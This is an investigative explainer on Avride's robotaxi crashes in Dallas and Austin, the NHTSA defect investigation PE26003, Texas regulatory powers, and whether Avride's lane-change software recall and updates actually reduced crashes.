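Waymo has driven more than a hundred times as far as Avride, so its early record may be a fairer comparison. Waymo passed one million miles with no one behind the wheel in January 2023, according to its *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023). Victor and colleagues (2023), also at Waymo, counted 20 contacts of any kind over that distance, two of them serious enough to meet the criteria for a federal database of tow-away crashes. Avride had at least 36 crashes and six tows over what was probably a shorter distance,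 even with operators in its cars.

Waymo's cars had much more practice by then, though, because the company had tested them for years with operators on board. Avride compares even less favorably with that earlier supervised driving. In 2020, Waymo reported 18 actual contacts in 6.1 million miles, or about 3 per million. Those miles were in the suburbs of Phoenix, where wide roads and light traffic make driving easier than in central Dallas.

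Under the reporting rules that apply to Avride, Waymo's current rate is probably no higher than about 8 reports per million miles. Platform Aeronaut's index has 753 reports from all companies for January through June 2026, including some about Tesla's driver assistance. Waymo probably drove at least 95 million miles in those six months, since its published total rose from 127 million at the end of September 2025 to 270 million at the end of June 2026. The upper limit of 8 assumes that all 753 reports were Waymo's.

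Part of the gap could come from differences in reporting. Since June 2025, companies have not had to report minor crashes below a certain level of property damage, but Avride has reported some with no damage. Waymo may leave such crashes out. Even if half of Avride's crashes fell below the threshold and were excluded, its rate would still be about 26 per million, more than three times Waymo's ceiling.

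Tesla is in some ways a better comparison because it was also a newcomer with human monitors in its cars. It reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The news site Electrek estimated from Tesla's mileage data that the fleet had driven about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026.

| Fleet | Human on board to supervise | Miles | Crashes | Per million miles |
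|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avride, December 2025–March 2026 | Yes | About 0.7 million | At least 36 | 51 |
| Tesla, Austin, from June 2025 | Yes | About 0.8 million | 14 | 18 |
| Waymo, first driverless million | No | 1 million | 20 | 20 |
| Waymo, supervised, to 2020 | Mostly | 6.1 million | 18 | 3 |
| Waymo, January–June 2026 | No | About 95 million | At most 753 | At most 8 |

Avride's rate is by far the highest in the table. The comparison with Tesla is the least certain because both mileages are estimates. If Avride had driven 900,000 miles in its four months and Tesla only 600,000 in its eight, the gap would be much smaller, with rates of 40 and 23.

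Tesla has since announced more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that it wasn't clear whether the total included supervised driving or testing before the paid service began. Dividing the 14 early crashes by this later total would give Tesla a low but meaningless crash rate. Zoox also files crash reports with NHTSA, but its crash rate can't be compared here without mileage for the same period.

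### An unusual mix of crashes

A fleet's mix of crash types can be informative even when its mileage is uncertain, because each type's share of crashes doesn't depend on miles. In NHTSA's January 2026 study, again the baseline here, 31% of light-vehicle crashes were rear-end collisions, 21% were sideswipes and similar collisions between vehicles going the same way, and 20% fell into a miscellaneous group, mostly other vehicles backing into the automated one. Another 10% were single-vehicle collisions with something ahead.

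Wiacek found that the automated vehicle was stopped in about 60% of the crashes in which its software was driving, and in 58% of those with an operator on board. Avride's vehicle was stopped in 17% of the company's 36 crashes.

Hits from behind also made up a much smaller share of Avride's crashes than usual. In the study, another vehicle ran into the back of the automated one in 156 (57%) of the 272 crashes that happened with an operator on board and the software driving at impact. Avride had 33 crashes, excluding three in which an operator had taken over. At the usual share, about 19 of the 33 would have been hits from behind, but only three or four were.

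Lane changes account for a larger share of Avride's crashes than of those in the study. Avride's car was changing lanes in four of the 33 crashes, or 12%. Three are on ODI's list, and the fourth happened in Austin in December and is also recorded as a lane change by Platform Aeronaut. In a fifth crash, the car was merging on a highway. In the study, about three of the automated vehicles that were sideswiped with an operator on board were changing lanes, and one other automated vehicle sideswiped somebody else. That makes at most four lane changes out of 272 crashes, or 1.5%.

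If Avride's true share were 1.5%, the chance of four or more such crashes in 33 would be about 1 in 600. That overstates the certainty, because the baseline comes from only four crashes, and the study may have counted some lane changes in other categories that it didn't break down. Still, the difference is large, and ODI's selection can't explain it, because the comparison uses all of Avride's known crashes.

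Collisions with objects are less unusual. Avride's cars had four, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14068*: with the dumpster, the open pickup door, a road sign lying in the lane and a yield sign that tilted toward the approaching car. These make up 12% of Avride's crashes. In the study, single-vehicle collisions made up 8% of crashes with an operator on board and the software driving. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

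Assertive driving could explain why Avride's cars have relatively few hits from behind and relatively many lane-change crashes. An assertive car keeps moving, so it is hit from behind less often than a hesitant car that brakes when other drivers don't expect it, but it runs into others more often. ODI described Avride's cars as assertive after watching the videos.

The reporting change could also explain some of the missing rear-end crashes, since nearly all of the study's data came from before June 2025, when companies still had to report even trivial bumps. But a higher threshold would also remove gentle lane-change scrapes, and it would not explain why Avride's cars rear-ended three other vehicles.

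## How does NHTSA investigate, and what powers do it and Texas have?

NHTSA never approved Avride's software, because US law does not require federal approval before a company sells a vehicle or puts one on the road. The agency can investigate afterwards, demand internal records and order a recall. Texas can cite Avride for traffic violations, and it can suspend the company's authorization to run driverless cars if they are likely to seriously injure someone. Before it removes the operators, Avride does not have to prove to either government that its software drives well.

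### No driving test

Vehicle makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA can check a certification later. For example, it was reviewing Tesla's certification of the Cybercab soon after the car reached the streets, according to *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets* (Holt, 2026).

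Avride adds sensors, computers and software to an ordinary Hyundai Ioniq 5. No federal standard covers how well that software has to drive. A company needs an exemption only if it wants to leave out something the standards require, such as a brake pedal, so Avride should not need one as long as it keeps the Ioniq's ordinary controls. NHTSA was working on the exemption process in 2026, and its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) invited comments on exemptions for commercial automated vehicles.

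NHTSA therefore mostly reacts to problems. Vehicle Service Pros' *U.S. Department of Transportation releases autonomous vehicle guidance* described this as the agency's typical approach in 2016, with recalls following when someone finds a defect in vehicles already on the road. New technology reaches the public faster this way, and regulators have no agreed test they could use beforehand to judge whether software can drive well in a city. But evidence of a fault often comes from crashes with people who never agreed to take part in a trial, like the driver of the van in Dallas.

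### What is a safety defect?

NHTSA can require a recall when a defect is related to "motor vehicle safety". *Title 49—Transportation*, the relevant part of federal law, defines this as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance. *Title 49, United States Code*, an older text of the same law, defines "defect" less helpfully, as a term that "includes any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material".

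Courts have had to define what counts as a defect. In 1975, in a case about broken wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal use. "Significant" means only more than a trivial number, judged by how often the part fails, how often similar parts fail and how much the part matters for safety. The government does not have to prove the engineering cause of the failures.

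Avride's lane changes fit this test fairly well. Three crashes is a small number, but the fleet had only about 200 cars, such crashes are rare in other companies' automated vehicles, and steering is essential to safety. The two collisions with stationary objects would be a harder case, because other fleets have such collisions too.

Software can also be defective before it has caused a crash. In a 2016 enforcement bulletin, NHTSA took the position that once engineers know the cause of a software hazard, a defect exists even if nothing has failed yet (quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, *NHTSA Publishes Automated Safety Technologies Guidance*, 2016). The bulletin applies to automated technology up to fully self-driving vehicles. In it, NHTSA tells companies to contact the agency promptly when they discover a safety risk, although it describes the bulletin as its current views and not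 a final agency action (NHTSA, 2016).

The recall law covers Avride's software even though nobody has ever bought it. The law mainly concerns products that people buy, but the legal definition of vehicle equipment includes additions to a vehicle that a company has "manufactured or sold", so making the software is enough. Avride evidently accepts this, since it filed its recall under equipment and described the cars as "retrofitted test vehicles".

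In a normal recall, the company writes to owners, and dealers repair the vehicles for free. Avride told NHTSA that it had no owners or dealers to notify because it owns and operates all the cars itself. It can update the whole fleet without waiting for anyone to bring a car in for repair. But a recall notice also warns people about the product they are using, and nobody had to send one to Avride's passengers.

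A company has five working days to notify NHTSA once it decides that a safety defect exists. Avride's Safety Board made that decision on August 13, 2026, and the recall report is dated August 19, the fourth working day. Courts have held that the duty also begins when a company *should* have decided, so that it can't gain time by putting off the decision. This could matter for Avride because it had finished installing the updates in April that it credits with fixing the problem. There is no public sign that NHTSA considers the report late.

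### From crash reports to a recall

An investigation by NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) can go through five stages. The table shows the targets NHTSA has traditionally given the public.

| Stage | What happens | Usual target |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | ODI looks for patterns in complaints, company reports and crash reports | None |
| Preliminary evaluation | ODI gathers information, mostly from the company | About 4 months |
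| Engineering analysis | ODI studies the suspected defect in more detail and may run its own tests | About 1 year |
| Recall request | NHTSA asks the company for a recall and gives its reasons | None |
| Recall order | NHTSA makes an initial decision, hears the company and the public, and can then order a recall | None |

No fixed number of reports starts an investigation. ODI had six reports about brakes in certain Acura cars when it sent Honda NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25015-01* (2026) at the preliminary stage. It had 32 reports about trucks that braked for no reason when it sent Daimler NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) during an engineering analysis. By that standard, 16 crashes from one small fleet were more than enough to start an investigation.

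ODI often misses its targets. A preliminary evaluation of Tesla's driver assistance that began in 2024 did not become an engineering analysis until 2026.

Few cases get as far as an order. Companies can challenge an order in court, but most prefer to avoid a public dispute by announcing a recall, which they can do at any stage. ODI can also close a case at any stage. Closing a case does not mean that NHTSA has found the product safe, and the agency usually states this in its closing documents.

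ODI's main tool is the information request, a letter of questions that the company has to answer. NHTSA's July 2026 letter to Tesla contains 24 requests, and Tesla had about six weeks to respond. ODI asked for the fleet's monthly mileage in each driving mode. For each crash, it asked for the software version, vehicle data logs, video and the time between the last visibility alert and the crash. It also asked for drafts and internal messages. Avride's answers to similar questions would settle many of the uncertainties about its crash rate and its operators' reactions.

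ODI also asked Tesla to list every change it had made that might relate to the suspected defect. For each one, Tesla had to state whether it planned a recall and, if not, give its technical or legal reasons. This makes it hard for a company to fix a safety problem quietly with a software update instead of a recall.

A late, incomplete or inaccurate answer can cost a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. At the full daily rate, one violation would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum, while 24 unanswered questions would take about seven months if NHTSA treated each as a separate violation. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is also a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison.

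Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of their answers confidential, but they must also submit a redacted public version, so some of Avride's answers could become public.

These powers are slow to take effect. NHTSA does not license robotaxi fleets, so it has no license to suspend. To get Avride's cars off the road during the investigation, it would have to persuade the company or go to court.

NHTSA can also revisit a case after a recall. In February 2026 it opened a "recall query" into General Motors engines that had reportedly failed after the company's recall repair, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ26001-01* (2026). In November it was examining whether a 2025 software recall had stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses illegally, according to Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

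### The Avride investigation so far

NHTSA opened the Avride case, PE26003, as a preliminary evaluation on May 6, 2026. Its opening résumé lists no complaints made directly to ODI, which is not surprising because the cars have no private owners. Without the crash reports that Avride had to file, ODI might not have noticed the pattern.

ODI based the résumé's allegations about lane changes, other vehicles in the car's path and stationary objects on a "preliminary review" of video from each crash. ODI has not concluded that any of these failures is a safety defect.

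ODI also kept the option of expanding the investigation to other driving behaviors if new evidence raises doubts about how the software handles them. For example, it could look at the car that hesitated during a left turn before its operator took over and backed into a Jeep.

Figures for the size of Avride's fleet differ. ODI estimated 200 vehicles in May, and Avride recalled 223 in August. But Texas's public database of authorized automated vehicles listed 317 Avride vehicles when it opened on May 28, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). Quartz (2026) gives the same figure.

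The recall covers cars that used Avride's software before the July 14 release, so the other 94 had presumably not run it by then. That would be odd, because an applicant in Texas must state that each listed vehicle is equipped with an automated driving system (ADS). Avride may have registered cars that it was still fitting out, or one of the counts may be wrong. If the recall count is too low, cars that ran the old software are missing from the recall.

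ODI sent Avride an information request on June 26, about seven weeks after it opened the case. Avride responded six weeks later, on August 7. Tesla was given about as long, so the response was probably on time. Neither document turned up in NHTSA's public files, and what little is known about them comes from Avride's recall report.

According to that report, the request covered 21 incidents and any others that involved certain "subject behaviors". Avride names only one of them, a lane change in which the car does not yield to someone close by in the next lane who has the "right-of-way". This wording is closer to traffic law than the résumé's, and it makes it harder to argue that other drivers caused the crashes.

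Avride decided on the recall six days after it responded. The request may have prompted that decision. Avride said its joint review of the incidents began on June 26, the day of the request. If ODI asked Avride the same question about software changes that it asked Tesla, Avride had to either recall the old software or explain why its fixes did not require a recall. This is an inference from the dates and the letter to Tesla, but it would explain why Avride recalled software that it said it had already replaced.

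NHTSA's leadership has tried to appear both friendly to the industry and strict about safety. In a July 8 letter to driverless developers, NHTSA (2026) called this a "Goldilocks approach". The agency praised its own cuts to red tape, then complained that automated vehicles had blocked ambulances and driven into emergency scenes. It rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and promised enforcement against developers that do not address significant safety concerns.

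NHTSA is unlikely to accept rarity as an excuse from Avride, because changing lanes next to a van is far more common than meeting an ambulance. The letter, however, was not about lane changes or cars with operators.

No closing document for PE26003 had turned up in NHTSA's files as of December 5, 2026, and The Machine Record, which tracks the case, listed no closure or upgrade to an engineering analysis. The investigation therefore appears to still be open after seven months, well past the traditional four-month target.

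The recall gives ODI a reason to close the part of the case about lane changes, if ODI accepts that the updates worked. The recall does not cover the other alleged failures, such as hitting a dumpster or running into the back of a pickup. ODI could still upgrade the case to study those, ask Avride for more information, or decide that there is too little evidence to continue.

### What can Texas do?

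A 2017 law explicitly allowed automated vehicles on Texas highways with or without a human operator, according to the Texas Department of Transportation's summary *Current Texas laws*. It also barred cities from regulating them. The state did little more until 2025, when lawmakers created an authorization for driverless commercial vehicles in *S.B. No. 2807*, which passed the House by 96 votes to 42 and the Senate by 30 to 1.

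The new law took effect on September 1, 2025, but companies did not have to comply until May 28, 2026, after the state adopted its rules. All 16 crashes happened before the compliance deadline.

Cities still can't regulate automated vehicles. During the state's rulemaking, Dallas asked the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to require companies to submit their crash histories. Austin wanted the rules to specify what data companies must give cities, including collisions the companies report to NHTSA. The DMV refused both requests in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) because the law did not give it the authority.

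Austin relies on an online log of incidents that residents and city departments report, and staff pass safety concerns on to the companies. The city warns that it does not validate these reports. Dallas, where most of Avride's crashes happened, had no public log in May, according to the Dallas Observer's *AI, take the wheel*.

The Texas DMV must approve an authorization if the company's paperwork is complete. The company has to state that its vehicles can obey traffic laws, record data and stop safely if the system fails, and that they meet the registration, insurance and federal requirements. It also has to file a plan for emergency services, and the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists one from Avride. An authorization is free and never expires, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The application does not include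 a driving test, and an open federal investigation is not a ground for refusal.

It is debatable whether a company needs an authorization for cars with an operator on board. The requirement applies to commercial trips "without a human driver", and the law defines a human driver as someone in the vehicle who "controls all or part of the dynamic driving task". Avride's operators normally control nothing while the software drives, which suggests they aren't human drivers under this definition. But the law includes "monitoring the vehicle and the roadway" in the driving task, and monitoring is most of an operator's job.

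The second reading seems more natural for a trained person who sits at the wheel and can brake at any moment, but the DMV has not settled the question. It has ruled out remote staff because they are not in the vehicle. When Austin asked whether companies need authorization for testing and mapping, the DMV replied that this depends on the facts. Avride has authorized vehicles anyway, so the answer mainly affects how the state could use its powers against the company now.

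The Texas DMV can suspend, revoke or restrict an authorization for unsafe operation only if a vehicle has caused "serious bodily injury" or is likely to. Texas DMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) defines this as death or a substantial risk of it, serious permanent disfigurement, or long-term loss of a bodily function. Since June the public has been able to report such dangers online, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026).

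Avride's 16 crashes were probably too minor to meet the Texas threshold, unless the DMV concluded that the same fault was likely to seriously injure someone at a higher speed. NHTSA only has to find an unreasonable risk of accidents, so it can act on a pattern of minor crashes even when Texas cannot.

Even when the threshold is met, the company first gets a reasonable period to fix the problem and certify the fix. If it doesn't, the DMV can suspend its authorization, and the company can ask for a review and then a hearing. If the hearing does not take place within 60 days of the DMV's final decision, the company automatically regains its authorization.

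The DMV can act much faster over paperwork, suspending an authorization immediately if a company fails to provide updated documents, which are normally due within five days of a request. The department told Dallas it could make such a request when it suspects a safety problem. This gives it some indirect leverage, but a company that answers on time keeps its authorization.

### Who gets the ticket?

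When an automated driving system (ADS) is engaged, Texas law treats the system as the vehicle's operator. The citation for a traffic violation goes to the vehicle's owner or, if the vehicle is running under an authorization, to the company that holds the authorization. For Avride's cars, both are Avride. The person in the driver's seat does not get the citation, even if they should have stopped the car.

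The special rule applies only while the ADS is engaged. The operator who backed into the Jeep had taken over the driving, so police could cite that person as they could any other driver.

The earlier law would have led to much the same result for the 16 crashes, because it treated the owner of the ADS as the vehicle's operator for traffic violations, whether or not the owner was in the car. NHTSA wrote that the crashes might involve traffic violations, but the state and local police enforce traffic law, not NHTSA. It isn't clear from the public record whether they cited Avride for any of the crashes.

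A ticket would have little effect on the company. The ordinary fine for an unsafe lane change in Texas is at most $200, plus court costs. For human drivers, the greater threat is losing their license after repeated violations, but Texas does not require a license when an ADS is driving, and tickets alone are not a ground for suspending an authorization. The state therefore has no real way to respond to a fleet that has many minor crashes, as Avride's appears to have had so far.

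### What can Uber do?

Uber could act faster than NHTSA or Texas. Its app assigns cars to passengers, so it could pause Avride's service or limit it to easier streets without proving a defect. Uber has also invested in Avride, and its further funding depends partly on milestones. But the terms of the partnership are not public, and a pause might cost Uber money.

Uber has legal duties of its own. Under the 2025 law, a company that arranges rides through an app is a transportation network company whether the vehicles are automated or driven by people. State rules about "drivers" also apply to automated vehicles, except for rules that make sense only for a human. Checks of a driver's license and record probably fall under that exception, so Uber may not have to screen Avride's software as it screens human drivers.

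Uber does not appear to have commented publicly on the investigation. It has kept offering the rides, and Koetsier's November count of more than 100,000 rides was at least 30,000 higher than any total Avride had announced by the time the investigation began. In August, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, speaking about robotaxis in general, argued that they should spread in a "slower" and "more deliberate" way than AI has, to avoid a public backlash, according to Yildirim (2026), in *‘They've Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*. Uber also expected to commit more than $10 billion to automated vehicles over the coming years.

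## What did Avride recall, and did the software updates work?

Avride recalled every software release that its 223 cars had used before July 14, 2026, because the software could steer a car into the next lane without leaving enough room for a vehicle already there. The company says three updates in early 2026 fixed this. But in April, a car running a release slightly newer than those updates changed lanes into a pickup in Austin, so they probably did not fully solve the problem. Lane-change crashes may have become rarer, but there have been too few to be sure.

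### A recall of software that was already gone

Unlike most recalls, Avride's mainly concerned a fault that the company believed its software updates had already fixed. According to the recall report that NHTSA published, Avride's Safety Team identified the fault and those updates in a review of the crashes, near misses and disengagements, which it finished on August 13. The company's Safety Board decided the same day to notify NHTSA because of "the circumstances that existed prior to the software updates". Avride submitted the report on August 19, and NHTSA acknowledged it on August 26.

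Avride evidently thought it still had to report the defect after replacing the software. The company says it recognized the defect only when it reviewed all the incidents together, a review it began the day NHTSA sent its information request.

Three of Avride's cars had lane-change crashes in December, two of which are among the 16 under investigation, and the company released the first of the three updates on January 5. If engineers wrote that update because of the crashes, Avride had noticed the dangerous behavior seven months before its Safety Board acted on it. But Avride has not said what prompted the update, and developers often adjust how their cars change lanes, so it may have been a routine improvement made without anyone judging the old software unsafe.

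### What the updates changed

Avride released RC-01-05 on January 5 and RC-03-26 on March 26, with RC-01-23 in between. The release numbers appear to be dates. Together, the updates limited the car's sideways moves, enforced "target-lane restrictions" (probably rules about which lanes the car may enter, and when), and stopped the car from changing lanes when the software identified a possible conflict. Avride has not explained which release made which change. It finished installing RC-03-26 across the fleet on April 27, 32 days after releasing it.

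Readers can check part of this account against Avride's crash reports. Avride didn't identify the software release for any of the 16 crashes under investigation, but it began doing so for crashes in April. At least 21 reports cover crashes from April through June, including eight from June listed in Platform Aeronaut's index.

| Release | Role in the recall | Crash reports, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
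| RC-01-05 | Part of the fix | None |
| RC-01-23 | Part of the fix | 4, all in Dallas in April |
| RC-03-26 | Part of the fix | None |
| RC-03-27 | Not mentioned | 6, in April and May |
| RC-04-17 | Not mentioned | 9, from April to June |
| RC-05-15 | Not mentioned | 2, both in Austin |
| RC-07-14 | Adds a warning for operators | None, because it came out later |

The reports are consistent with Avride's date for the end of the rollout. Some cars were still running RC-01-23 in April, but none of the 13 reports from May and June lists a release older than RC-03-27. RC-03-27 is probably RC-03-26 with a small correction or a different label, but Avride has not explained the difference.

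New releases also seem to reach Austin before Dallas, where Uber's passengers ride. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14871* (2026) lists RC-04-17 on a car in Austin that a pickup ran into at a red light in April. In Dallas, that release first appears in a May report. By June a car in Austin had RC-05-15, while all seven cars that crashed in Dallas that month had RC-04-17. Testing new software away from passengers first is sensible, but it makes passengers wait longer for any fix.

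### When did the defect end?

The public documents give three different cutoffs for the defective software. Avride described the recalled software as everything before the July 14 release, but in describing the remedy it wrote that the fault ended on April 27. In its August 26 letter, NHTSA described the defective software as "versions prior to RC-01-05". The Machine Record still gave the RC-01-05 cutoff on December 5.

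The February crash in Dallas, in which an Avride car changed lanes into a pickup, happened at least 27 days after RC-01-05 came out and at least nine days after RC-01-23. By NHTSA's definition, it involved the defect only if the car still had software from before January 5.

That is possible but not very likely. If RC-01-05 took as long to reach every car as RC-03-26 did, the last cars received it around February 6. A crash in the first days of February could have involved the old software, but a later one probably didn't. Avride's report on the crash, as Platform Aeronaut reproduces it, doesn't give the day or the software release. The same car had RC-03-27 by April, when a driver hit it from behind at a red light in Dallas and pushed it into an SUV, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14815* (2026).

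If the car was running RC-01-05 or a later release in February, the first update did not fix the fault. Avride credits all three releases with the fix, which also suggests that the first was not enough. NHTSA's cutoff is therefore probably too early. The agency asked Avride to check the description and report any errors, but there is no public sign that either has corrected it.

The 223-car figure also fits a later cutoff better. NHTSA put the fleet at about 200 cars in May, so some of the 223 probably joined it after January and never ran software older than RC-01-05.

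### The April crash in Austin

One afternoon in April, an Avride car was driving west in the right lane of an Austin street when it came to a work truck blocking the lane. The car signaled and began to move left at 11 mph. Its left side hit the right side of a pickup going straight in the left lane, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14818* (2026). Both vehicles were damaged, and nobody reported an injury.

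This was almost a repeat of the December crash in Dallas, in which an Avride car moved left around a parked pickup and into a van. Avride again didn't describe any mistake by the other driver. It also didn't describe any action by the operator, who had little time to react, because a car traveling at 11 mph and an angle of 10 degrees moves a meter sideways in about 1.2 seconds.

The car was running software version RC-03-27. If the release numbers are dates, that version came out a day after the last update in Avride's fix and presumably included all of it. In that case, the software should have blocked the lane change if it identified the pickup as a conflict, so either it did not identify the conflict or the block did not work.

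Avride must have known about this crash when it wrote the recall report, because it had reported the crash in May. In June, NHTSA also asked Avride about any other incidents in which a car changed lanes without yielding to someone close by, a description that fits this crash well. Yet Avride wrote in August that its updates had "resolved" the problem "on all of the affected vehicles".

RC-03-27 might have been a separate version of the software without the final fix, or the pickup might have sped up after the lane change began. But Avride hasn't published either explanation, so it's too early to call the problem "resolved."

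A June crash in Dallas is a less clear example. An Avride car was in the middle lane of a one-way street, with an SUV beside it in the lane to its left. The car entered an intersection as the light turned yellow and began to turn left from what Avride calls "a non-turning lane". Its front left touched the SUV's front right at 4 mph, damaging neither vehicle, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-15587* (2026).

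Avride recorded this movement as a left turn, but to turn left from the middle lane, the car had to cross the SUV's lane. The crash therefore seems to fit the recall, which covers any "lateral maneuver into an adjacent lane" that fails to yield to a vehicle there. The car was running RC-04-17, an even newer release. The crash may have happened anyway because the new limits apply to lane changes but not to turns.

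### Have lane-change crashes become rarer?

The reports give only the month of each crash, and May and June are the only months in the table entirely after April 27. The mileage is a rough estimate from Avride's published totals. The last column counts collisions in which the Avride car touched another vehicle while changing lanes. One of the first four such collisions, in Austin in December, is not among the 16 crashes under investigation.

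| Period | Miles | All reported crashes | Lane-change collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| December–March | 700,000 | At least 36 | 4 |
| April | 200,000 | At least 8 | 1 |
| May–June | 400,000 | At least 13 | 0 |

The drop from five lane-change collisions to none could easily be luck. If the risk per mile never changed, each of the five collisions had a 69% chance of happening before May, because Avride's cars drove 69% of the miles in those months. All five would then happen before May about 16% of the time. If the June turn is counted as a sixth collision, the chance that at least five of the six would happen before May is about 40%.

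Sorting the crashes by software version is a better test, because the car in the April crash already had the newer release. If half of April's miles were on RC-03-27 or later, Avride's cars had four lane-change collisions in about 800,000 miles on older software (5 per million miles) and one in about 500,000 miles on newer software (2 per million). If the newer software made no difference, a drop at least that large would still happen by chance about a third of the time.

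Avride's fleet is too small to show quickly whether the updates worked. Even if the old rate was exactly 5 lane-change collisions per million miles, the cars would have to drive about 600,000 miles on the new software without one to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. That would take about three months, and a car running the new software already had such a collision in April.

The total number of crashes is just as inconclusive. Avride's cars had at least 21 crashes in about 600,000 miles, or about 35 per million miles, down from about 51 between December and March. The 95% interval for the later rate is about 22 to 54, which includes the earlier rate.

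Avride has better evidence than crash counts for judging the updates. It could compare how often operators had to take over during lane changes with each release, or how close the cars came to other vehicles. It could also replay the December recordings with the new software to see whether the car would still move toward the van. The recall report includes no such results.

### When the car stops partway

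Some of the spring crashes suggest that the cars had become more likely to abandon a lane change. In May, a car running RC-03-27 in Dallas braked partway through a lane change, and a box truck hit the car behind it, according to Platform Aeronaut. That same month, another car with the same release was merging into a middle lane when a driver on the far side began to enter it without signaling. The Avride car stopped, as did a second Avride car behind it, and another driver then hit the second car, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-15100* (2026).

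In both cases the Avride car avoided the vehicle it was moving toward, as the updates were supposed to ensure, but vehicles farther back were damaged.

Stopping without changing lanes can also lead to a crash. One night in April, an Avride car in Dallas slowed almost to a stop in the left lane. Avride's account doesn't give a reason. An SUV moved right to go around it and hit a pickup, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-15016* (2026). The Avride car was still running RC-01-23.

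Other drivers also rear-ended Avride cars more often, in five of the 21 crashes from April through June compared with three or four of the 33 earlier crashes in which the software was driving. In the two rear-end crashes in June, a pickup failed to stop behind an Avride car at a flashing red light, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-15554* (2026), and another hit one slowing for a right turn, according to *Report 31101-15555* (2026).

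That change would be expected if Avride had made its cars less assertive, but it is small enough to be due to chance, and neither June report describes the Avride car doing anything unusual.

### A warning for the operator

Avride's July update, RC-07-14, adds a different kind of protection by warning the operator of a possible collision during a sideways move. On August 8 it was on 60% of the fleet, or about 134 of the 223 cars, and Avride aimed to install it on the rest by August 31. The company described it as a precaution "should the lateral-maneuver behavior ever reoccur", although the April crash suggests that the behavior had already recurred.

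A warning could help an operator who has only a second or so to act, because the operator would not have to work out whether the car is about to wait for a gap or move into a van. But the warning has to come early enough, and the software has to detect the problem. Avride's stated cause was that the software made bad moves with high confidence. If the warning uses the same predictions as the planner, it may fail to go off when the operator needs it most. A separate check, such as measuring the distance to the next vehicle, would be more useful. Avride has not said which method it uses.

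The warning will also be useless once Avride removes the operators, which it plans to do in 2027, because the cars will then have to avoid collisions by themselves.

There is no evidence yet about how well the warning works. Platform Aeronaut's list had no Avride crashes for July when it was copied on September 1. NHTSA has since published reports from later months, including one from September described in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, so the agency's newer files may include Avride crashes that would help show whether the warning works.

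Avride promised to amend its recall report with the date it finished installing RC-07-14. NHTSA also requires eight quarterly progress reports, followed by three annual ones. The first is due within 30 days of the end of the quarter in which a company notifies purchasers. Avride has no purchasers, so the starting date is unclear. If the count starts from the quarter of the recall, the first report is due by October 30.

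Neither the amended report nor a quarterly report had appeared in NHTSA's public files as of December 5, 2026. Avride may have filed them without NHTSA posting them, but no public information confirms that the remaining 40% of the fleet received the warning.

### What the recall leaves out

The recall covers lane changes, only one of the behaviors that NHTSA listed when it opened the investigation. It doesn't cover failing to stop for a slow or stationary vehicle ahead, failing to avoid a vehicle entering the car's lane, or hitting an object partly blocking the lane. Three of the 16 crashes happened during lane changes, two in December and one in February. The other 13 involved behaviors that the recall doesn't cover.

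Avride may have improved most at stopping for vehicles ahead, although its recall report doesn't describe an update for this. Its cars ran into the back of three vehicles in December and January. The available reports from February through June include no other such crash, apart from the one in which a driver pushed an Avride car into an SUV. If the risk had stayed the same, there would have been only a 1% to 4% chance of all three crashes happening in the first two months, depending on how far the cars drove in December. This is stronger evidence of improvement than the lane-change figures, but it still calls for caution because striking patterns are easy to find when looking through many kinds of crashes.

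An Avride car handled this situation well in one April crash. When the SUV ahead of it stopped abruptly in a Dallas parking lot, the Avride car stopped too. The SUV then reversed into it, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14909* (2026).

Collisions with vehicles entering the Avride car's path remained common, making up 10 of the 21 crashes. In three of them, the other driver ran a red light. The worst was in Dallas in April, when an Avride car going 29 mph entered an intersection on a yellow light and a car coming from the right hit it. The Avride car's side airbags deployed, and both vehicles needed a tow. Avride first reported minor injuries but later wrote that its operator had not been hurt, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14813* (2026). The other two happened in May, one in Austin, according to *Report 31101-15148* (2026), and one in Dallas, according to *Report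 31101-15189* (2026).

It would be unfair to blame the software for not avoiding every driver who runs a red light. The Avride car also had little reason to expect what two other drivers did. In June, an SUV ran a stop sign and turned the wrong way into a one-way street, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-15475* (2026). Another SUV failed to stop at a four-way intersection in a parking lot, according to *Report 31101-15578* (2026).

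The remaining five crashes are closer to what NHTSA is investigating, because there was more to see beforehand. In June, an SUV in Dallas was approaching stopped traffic when it moved into the Avride car's lane without signaling, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-15391* (2026). A careful driver might have expected the SUV to change lanes. In April, a car waiting at a stop sign pulled out at the last second, according to *Report 31101-14926* (2026).

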